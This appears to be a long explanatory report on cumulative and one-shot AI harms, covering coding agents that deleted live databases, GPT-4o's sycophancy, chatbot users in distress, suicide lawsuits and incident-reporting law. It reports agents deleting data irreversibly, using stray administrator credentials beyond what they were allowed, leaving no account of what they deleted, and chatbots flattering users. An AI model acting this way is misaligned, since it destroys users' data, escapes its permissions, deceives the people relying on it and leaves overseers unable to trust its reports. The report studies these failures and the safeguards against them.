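A language model judges the severity of each violation, with a weight of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

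That is sensible, but the safety score has the same weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits a severe violation, such as deleting the customer's database, in 1% of tasks gets the same score. The formula also has no separate term for repair, so it doesn't measure how much a backup would help. The number of high-severity violations is more useful than the score for release decisions.

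The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, with moderate gains on a set of customer service tasks and hardly any on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks. Accuracy rose much more. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. Most coped well with broken tools, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

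The overall score excludes safety, so it doesn't show that newer agents are just as likely to delete a database. On safety, the newest models did clearly better, with fewer violations and few severe ones. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that on 63 rebuilt incidents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for five other models. Those percentages apply only to situations that had already led to an accident, so they can't replace the one in 10 million in the example above.

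Neither study could detect an error that rare. The customer service test had 26 tasks, or 130 runs per model. Even if no run included a severe violation and the runs were independent, the results would support an upper limit of only about 2% on the rate of severe violations per task. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 other safety tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied on pass or fail rates and only 36 distinguished levels of severity. They recommend combining a test's failure rate with an estimate of how often the situation arises in real use, as the worked example does with its count of commands.

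### Limiting what an agent can reach

The most direct way to prevent an agent from deleting data is to deny it permission. After the Lemkin incident, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments would not affect customers' data. Railway already offered tokens restricted to a single project, but Abdelwahab conceded that its setup process did not make this option obvious. Crane had complained that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited authority.

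Restricting an agent's permissions works less well when its job requires changing data. Kaya and colleagues repeated their trials with accounts restricted according to each database maker's advice, which mostly meant that agents could edit and delete records but not whole tables. The number of trials with permanent loss of original records fell from 48 to 0 on the Valkey database, but only from 31 to 29 on MySQL, and it stayed at 21 on PostgreSQL. When asked to free disk space, some agents that could no longer empty a table deleted its rows instead. In 24 of 4,032 trials, agents found and used an administrator's password that the researchers had left in a table, much as the PocketOS agent used the stray token.

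The restrictions had little effect on simple tasks, where success fell by at most nine percentage points. However, they block legitimate changes to a database's structure, which are a normal part of a developer's work. Someone then has to make those changes by hand or temporarily give the agent more authority.

### Undo and delay

Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect at once. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those commands. Customers keep paying for the storage during the delay, and anyone who needs to erase personal data quickly has to wait.

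A delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A deletion at six on a Friday evening becomes final at six on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The ClickHouse database allows eight minutes by default to restore a deleted table, which is little help if an agent is working overnight. People can't rely on the agent to report what it deleted, as Lemkin discovered. In at least 20% of the damaging trials that Kaya and colleagues ran, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns first. An automatic alert that doesn't depend on the agent would be safer.

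Restoring a database also cannot reverse effects outside the system, such as a sent email or a leaked password. After Crane restored the old backup, some newer customers were missing from the PocketOS database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Going back to an earlier state can also cause new harm, because the agent may repeat steps it has already taken. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security study in which this led to a double payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer dealt with effects outside the agent's system.

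### Confirmation that people stop reading

The remaining safeguard is to have a person approve the command. In tests by Wang and colleagues, none of the five models caused harm when a user had to confirm actions. But the user was a simulation that approved only what the task required, without the lapses of a tired or busy person.

In the worked example, an agent that asked before each of its 200 daily commands would take up about 17 minutes of a user's day, at five seconds per question. The user would encounter a destructive error about once in 137 years. Nobody can stay attentive when errors are that rare, and many people stop trying. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off the confirmation prompts because they interrupted work, although their agents could reach live databases. Two of the agents later deleted temporary tables there.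 The developers had meant to remove those tables, but nothing in the setup would have protected an important one.

Watching the agent may not be enough to prevent a deletion. Grigorev was watching when his agent proposed the destructive command, and he let it continue because he thought the list contained only duplicates. A question such as "Delete the course database and all its backups?" would have shown him what he was about to delete. *POLAR* (2026) proposes a related improvement, in which the system works out how to reverse an action and shows the user those steps before asking for approval. If the system finds no way to reverse it, the user knows to be careful.

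Wang and colleagues instead warned the agent about the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would wipe the live database. The warning reduced harm for all five models, and to 2% of sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. The method works only if somebody has already found the hazard, and a developer who knows that the tests wipe the live database would do better to connect them to a different database.

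Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and carries out deletions himself, which is safer but loses much of the time an agent saves. A rule that saves more time is for the agent to ask only before running commands that nobody can reverse, such as deleting the last backup or sending a payment. If these make up one command in 1,000, the user in the example gets one question every five days instead of 200 a day, and is more likely to read it.

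## Chatbots, distress and dependence

Flattery and emotional dependence are the clearest cumulative harms that chatbots can do to their users. One flattering reply does little damage, but months of them could change what a person believes or whom they confide in. Someone whose chatbot keeps agreeing with a mistaken belief may never discover the mistake, and may like the chatbot better for agreeing, whereas the owner of a deleted database usually discovers the loss within hours. OpenAI has already had to withdraw a model because of flattery.

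### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them more than it should. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

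OpenAI trains a model by having it write replies, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's own guidelines for its models.

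The automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A small number of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good scores more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

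A larger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Measuring flattery directly would have taken little effort. If the old version flatters people unduly in 1% of conversations and the new one in 2%, an evaluator who grades about 2,300 conversations from each has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Serious consequences are much harder to detect in a trial. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a grave outcome from one to two per million users a week. Even if the company could count every case, it would need about 24 million people in each group to have the same chance of noticing the increase within a week. A full release to 500 million users would cause 500 extra cases a week. A company therefore has to test before release for the behaviour it suspects of causing harm, and look for the harm itself afterwards.

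By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In the example above, five days with the faulty version would cause about 360 extra cases, compared with about 6,500 over three months.

However, this fault was easy to notice. A slight increase in agreement with users, only in conversations about relationships, might have lasted for months. Withdrawing an update also brings back the previous version's rate of harm, which may not be low, and can't undo what people have already done on the model's advice.

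OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned early trials with volunteers before some launches. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. These changes address the mistake, but they don't include a rate of sycophancy at which OpenAI would stop or withdraw a release. Setting that limit in advance would make it harder for OpenAI to base a release decision on popularity again.

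### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of serious distress or dependence. The numbers of people below are based on 800 million weekly users, the same figure used for the conversions in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

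| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The figures are also weekly, so they don't measure how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total for signs of psychosis or mania would be 560,000 if the same people showed them every week, and 29 million if different people did each week.

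OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially and include false alarms. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags three in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 0.07% of all users, and about 43% of those flags would be false alarms. If the false-alarm rate doubled, the estimate would rise to 0.1% even though nothing had changed for the users.

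Even perfect figures would not measure the harm that ChatGPT causes. People in distress look for someone to talk to, so a chatbot with no effect on mental health would still have many such conversations. If N people use a chatbot for a given period,

harm caused = N × (p₁ − p₀),

where p₁ is the share who come to harm and p₀ is the share who would have come to harm without it. OpenAI's figures provide neither p₁ nor p₀. The difference could even be negative, if the chatbot leads more people to get help than it makes worse. Attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, because it could not exist without the product, but some attached users may be no worse off.

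OpenAI also estimated that its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines on these subjects. It did not publish the starting rate, which determines how many people still get such a reply. For example, if 3% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had received one each week, a 65% reduction would lower the weekly number of people affected from 36,000 to 12,600.

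On deliberately difficult test conversations, an automated grader scored the new model as meeting the guidelines 91% of the time for suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, and 97% of the time for emotional reliance, up from 50%. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so small differences in such scores may mean little.

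ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates from October still applied, 630,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million signs of suicidal planning. But the update did not include new rates, and both the model and its users may have changed since then.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

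In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more specific ways a chatbot can harm its users. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values.

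A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a conversation had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if Claude confirmed a delusion or invented information.

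About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The rates of severe potential to distort value judgements and actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

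The rate varies widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If many more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate would fall with no improvement for people who ask about relationships.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Most still held it, and some had gone on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are probably too low, because many people don't go back to a chatbot to report regret.

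User ratings are a poor guide to this kind of harm. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted a false belief. Approval was below average only for kinds of harm whose signs often included regret. A company that trains a model on such ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, may therefore be rewarding harm that its users haven't noticed. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training, and its scores neither strongly favored nor penalized disempowering replies.

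Moderate or severe potential also rose in the rated sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the increase took several months. A shift towards personal subjects does not fully explain it, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a larger share of the ratings may have come from personal conversations as models made fewer ordinary mistakes. The rise is a good reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that Claude became more harmful.

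The rates are also uncertain. The 95% interval for adopted false beliefs is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it covers only sampling error, not mistakes by the AI grader. Over 95% of the grader's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. The study also covers only Claude and examines each conversation separately, so it can't follow a person from one week to the next.

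### Harm that no single reply reveals

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue that AI safety researchers underestimate harms that depend on a history of use, because they concentrate on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this *trajectory neglect*. In one of their examples, a user repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply offers sympathy and a plausible interpretation, and a reviewer would approve each one. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps supporting the same account, and the user finds it harder to consider any other.

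A failure rate per reply can't detect this pattern. Suppose 1,000 people each receive 2,700 replies over three months, and one reply in 1,000 endorses an unfounded belief. That makes 2,700 such replies in total. If they are evenly spread, each person gets about three, probably on unrelated subjects. But if 27 people get 100 each, all about the same conspiracy, the harm could be severe, even though the rate per reply is still 0.1%.

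Li and colleagues base much of their argument on social media, where users' choices affect what they see, which in turn affects their later choices. A chatbot could strengthen this feedback loop because it can write a new argument for each objection, remember what the user accepted, and carry a personal detail from one subject to another. But Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, in a position paper with no new data. They also accept that long use can be good for people. In one study, users of AI companions reported feeling less lonely for a while after each use.

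The evidence from longer studies is mixed. Li and colleagues describe a four-week randomised trial by Fang and others in which neither the way people talked to a chatbot nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and others, repeated contact with a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-life social interactions. That is better evidence that a style of reply can do harm, but three weeks is short compared with the months or years people use these products.

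OpenAI has started to look beyond single messages. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that record signs of serious risk for ChatGPT to consider in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. The company did not give the underlying rates, so the rise could have been from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests also measure what the model writes in simulated conversations, so they can't show whether real people are better off.

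### A target measured over months

A suitable target would limit how many more users suffer a defined harm over several months than in a comparison group. The company first has to choose the harm. Losing contact with friends, or a large worsening on a standard distress questionnaire, is closer to what matters than more hours of use, which is unsuitable because a person may use a chatbot more for good reasons.

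Few people would agree to give up chatbots for half a year, and those who did might differ from typical users. Researchers can more easily compare two versions, for example by randomly giving some volunteers one that agrees less readily or does not remember earlier conversations. Such a trial can't measure the total effect of having a chatbot, but it can show whether a particular design makes people worse off.

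Suppose 5% of the comparison group become seriously more isolated within six months, and the company will not accept a design that raises this to 5.5%. Across 900 million users, that increase would be 4.5 million more people. The company would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is very large for a psychological study but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

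The trial would provide little evidence about the people most at risk. If one participant in 300 were severely vulnerable, the rate Sharma and colleagues found per conversation, each trial group would include only about 100 such people. Even if their usual rate of isolation were also 5%, the trial could reliably detect only a rise to at least about 17%. A design could also reduce isolation from 5% to 4.9% for 99% of users while doubling it to 10% for the other 1%, and the average would still improve slightly. A company therefore needs to recruit extra volunteers from vulnerable groups, with safeguards and clinical advice, and set a separate limit for each group.

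Such a trial would also be slow relative to product development. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a six-month trial would span two or three versions. It would be more useful to study features that persist across updates, such as memory or how much the chatbot agrees with users, and to check each new version for sudden changes in behaviour. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar trigger for continuing harms, namely an abnormal change in their rate, severity or distribution.

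Li and colleagues expect the objection that long studies are costly and may delay useful products. They answer that the evidence should match the product's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need much less study than an assistant sold as a companion. They also warn against using safety to justify unlimited surveillance, since following someone's conversations for months requires very private information. They do not say how much harm is acceptable, so a company or regulator would still have to choose the limit.

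### Suicide and the limits of an average

Suicides linked to chatbots, like road deaths, may be a cumulative harm for society, but each one is irreversible for the person who dies. An acceptable rate across 900 million users therefore does not determine what a company owes a user who has just described a suicide plan.

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It argued that Raine had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not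 to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*). The company also said that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*).

A court would have to weigh those claims against the full record. But even 100 good replies would not make up for one that helped a suicidal teenager die. Repeated referrals may also be an inadequate safeguard, since a person who needs directing to help 100 times may need a different kind of response.

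The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon, shows why a filter for forbidden content may not be enough. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). The words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Neither word is dangerous, and only someone who read the whole exchange could judge what they meant to him.

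Other plaintiffs include a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Many such cases are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California.

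Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that it tried to make users dependent. The states' claims may be easier to prove than the families', because a state can compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal evidence and does not have to show what caused a particular death.

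OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement while the facts emerge in court, and says it will handle the cases with care and respect. In December 2026 it was still unclear whether the law could hold the company responsible. The number of lawsuits can't be used to estimate the rate of harm, because most people who are harmed never sue and some who do may be wrong about the cause. The lawsuits are still useful evidence because they can reveal whole conversations, which population statistics leave out.

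Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot prevents 200 suicides a year and contributes to 20. The net benefit is a good reason to keep the product available, but it does little to justify tolerating the 20 if a practical safeguard could prevent some of them. The British rule that industrial risks must be as low as reasonably practicable rests on the same principle. The case for acting is stronger for chatbots than for driverless cars, because a suicidal user may have told the chatbot what he intends to do, while a driverless car has no warning of which stranger will step in front of it.

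A company could therefore combine its limit on average harm with a much stricter one for conversations in which someone reveals a plan to die. The safeguard has to work in each of these conversations, and it fails if the model encourages the plan or helps with it. With 1.2 million such users a week, a safeguard that failed for one in 10,000 of them would fail 120 people every week. To support a claim that the failure rate is even that low, testers would need about 30,000 independent simulated cases without a failure. Computers can run that many, but each case should cover weeks of conversation, and a simulated user may not behave like a person in despair.

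The company also needs a way to respond when the model's replies don't help enough. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert after its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a concern. The feature could reach someone who ignores referrals to a helpline, but only if that person has turned it on. False alarms can also do harm, because users who fear that a private conversation will reach their family may stop confiding in anyone.

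## The "single incident" rule in law and the record of AI incidents

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. Its definition of a catastrophic risk covers only harm from "a single incident", so if a chatbot contributed to a hundred suicides in a year, they would probably not count as a catastrophe under the law.

### California's definition

According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. In that single incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

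- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The suicides fail this test both because they are separate events and because encouraging suicide is not on the list. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, falls in share prices, and information the public can find in much the same form without a model.

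Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, and follow it. The law doesn't forbid them from releasing a dangerous model. Like OpenAI's newer policy, which uses the same figures, it has no numerical limit on probability, only the phrase "foreseeable and material".

The definition also does not require the harm to be irreparable. An attack that destroys $1.1 billion of equipment meets it even if insurers replace everything within a year. The definition therefore identifies concentrated harms, but a one-shot catastrophic harm must also be beyond repair.

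Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police. Some incidents must be reported even if they cause fewer than 50 casualties. If a developer loses control of a model, it must report the incident if even one person is injured. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. But developers have to report stolen model weights only if the theft has led to a death or an injury, which could happen long afterwards and without the developer knowing.

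### How the wording changed

In July 2025, two months before the law passed, the bill set different limits. It required more than 100 casualties or $1 billion of damage, but the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill also covered cyberattacks in which the model only assisted, and any unauthorised access to model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt.

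By the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated 11 September, legislators had lowered the casualty threshold to 50 and removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct". The committee said they had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, but it didn't explain why they had removed those words. The lower threshold made the law stricter about single disasters, but the removal weakened it for harm that builds up.

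New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition, including its single-incident requirement (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). They also removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

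### The same loss, spread differently

Suppose that AI agents acting without human oversight steal $1.2 billion in a year.

| How the loss is spread | Loss per theft | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| One theft from one bank | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| 12 thefts from 12 banks, months apart | $100 million | No |
| 1.2 million frauds against individuals, spread over the year | $1,000 | No |
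| The same 1.2 million frauds, by one hijacked agent in one night | $1,000 | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the law doesn't define "incident". A court might treat the night's frauds as one incident or as 1.2 million. The July wording would have settled the matter, since the frauds were plainly one scheme. The casualty threshold also applies to each incident separately, so one attack that kills 51 people meets it, but ten attacks that kill 50 people each do not, even though they cause 500 deaths.

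There are good reasons for a rule like this. A limit on one event is easy to understand, and legislators wanted warning of the most severe risks without burdening smaller companies. Other laws already deal with fraud and dangerous products. If the frauds are spread over a year, the victims lose about $3.3 million a day, so a company that notices within a day or two can stop nearly all of the loss, but nobody has time to respond if they all happen in one night.

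A better unit might therefore be all the harm done before the developer can notice and stop it. This is close to ρk in Christiano's account of low-stakes settings, which is the damage possible before retraining can correct the model. By this measure, the frauds committed in one night count as a single $1.2 billion incident, while those spread over a year count as many small ones.

### Europe's broader criteria

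Developers of general-purpose AI models can choose to follow the European Union's code of practice as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The code has no minimum number of deaths and no single-incident rule. Appendix 1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) instead has three essential features of a systemic risk. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Six further features contribute to the assessment:

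- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise fast enough to outpace mitigations.
- It can compound, or set off other risks in a chain reaction.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A cumulative harm can qualify because of its reach, and a one-shot harm because of the damage a few people can do. Developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They must also consider a longer list of examples, including public mental health and intimate images made without consent.

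This breadth makes the code harder to apply than California's definition. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same harm.

The code sets fixed deadlines for incident reports. They run from the day a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text.

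| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable, and so is the theft of model weights, even if no one has been harmed yet. Developers may combine similar incidents into one report to save paperwork, but each incident must already be serious, so minor incidents don't become reportable however many there are.

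The code is also written as if every incident ends. Developers give its start and end dates, or their best estimates, and send an update every four weeks until they have resolved it. If a harm never stopped, they would have to send 13 updates a year for as long as the product exists.

### Three million images in eleven days

A case from early 2026 tested how well such rules deal with many small harms. Users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the flood of images from 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. X first restricted the feature on 8 January and tightened the restrictions on 14 January. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people after that, according to Engadget's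 *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" Grok images an hour over one day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in 11 days. With the help of an AI classifier, it labelled 12,995 of them as sexualised and 101 as likely to show children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million, that is about 3 million sexualised images and about 23,000 likely to show children. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images showing women at 1.8 million or more.

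Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for images of children and changes the total by only about 1%. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as sexualised and whether the classifier labelled images correctly. The Center's total works out at about 11,400 images an hour, well above Oh's figure, so the two counts probably used different definitions.

The images fall outside California's definition because no single image injured 50 people and making such images is not among the conduct it lists. Eleven days into the restrictions, Bloomberg reported in *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) that the tool was still operating in the US with limited government intervention.

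The EU code mentions such images by name, but they might fail its requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) points out that image generators have existed since about 2017. Grok extended their reach to everyone on a large social network.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues used the Grok case to test whether reporting rules catch the incidents they should. They reviewed 27 features of rules in other fields, from nuclear safety to banking, and reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order.

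1. *Causation:* was AI a cause, and how confident is the assessor?
2. *Scope:* do existing rules exclude the incident, as they often do for military uses?
3. *Immediate escalation:* did the model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control?
4. *Grouping:* does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
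5. *Severity:* has a recognised kind of harm reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. *Spread:* does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. *Irreversibility:* does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. *Near miss:* did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems share?

An assessor can escalate an incident for international coordination, issue an alert to share information, or discard it. Discarding an incident means only that it needs no international response; it may still have caused harm.

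| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Grok's sexualised images | Escalate | Grouping, then severity |
| An open database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Grouping, then severity |
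| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
| An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| The Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
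| Fake news campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Grouping, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian-linked network of over 280 websites planting disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Grouping, spread and irreversibility |

In four of the five escalations, the harm looked severe only when an assessor combined the cases. A single Grok image might score 2 or 3 for severity, and nobody can say whether a particular conversation caused a particular breakdown.

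Grouping was necessary to catch the harm from the images and the psychological harm, but it also took some judgement, because a strict reading of the scales might still have missed them. Gomez and colleagues report that neither harm reached level 4 in any one category on the numerically defined scales. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to add those scores together. Distress, dependence and loss of dignity fit badly on scales designed for deaths and financial losses. The scales also don't account for who was harmed, so an image of a child scores the same as one of an adult.

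The ricin case shows a different weakness in the framework. Assessors have to establish causation first, so one who can't confirm AI's role never considers whether the event was a near miss. Investigators often learn what a suspect asked a chatbot only months later. For a possible one-shot harm, it would be safer to issue an alert while AI's role is still unconfirmed.

Gomez and colleagues designed the framework and applied it themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. Ten hand-picked incidents are enough to show that a rule has a gap, but far too few to estimate how often the rule misses something.

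### Grouping incidents with one cause

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause, which California's law does not require of AI developers. DORA's thresholds for a serious incident are also much lower than California's, and include more than 100,000 affected clients or a loss above €100,000.

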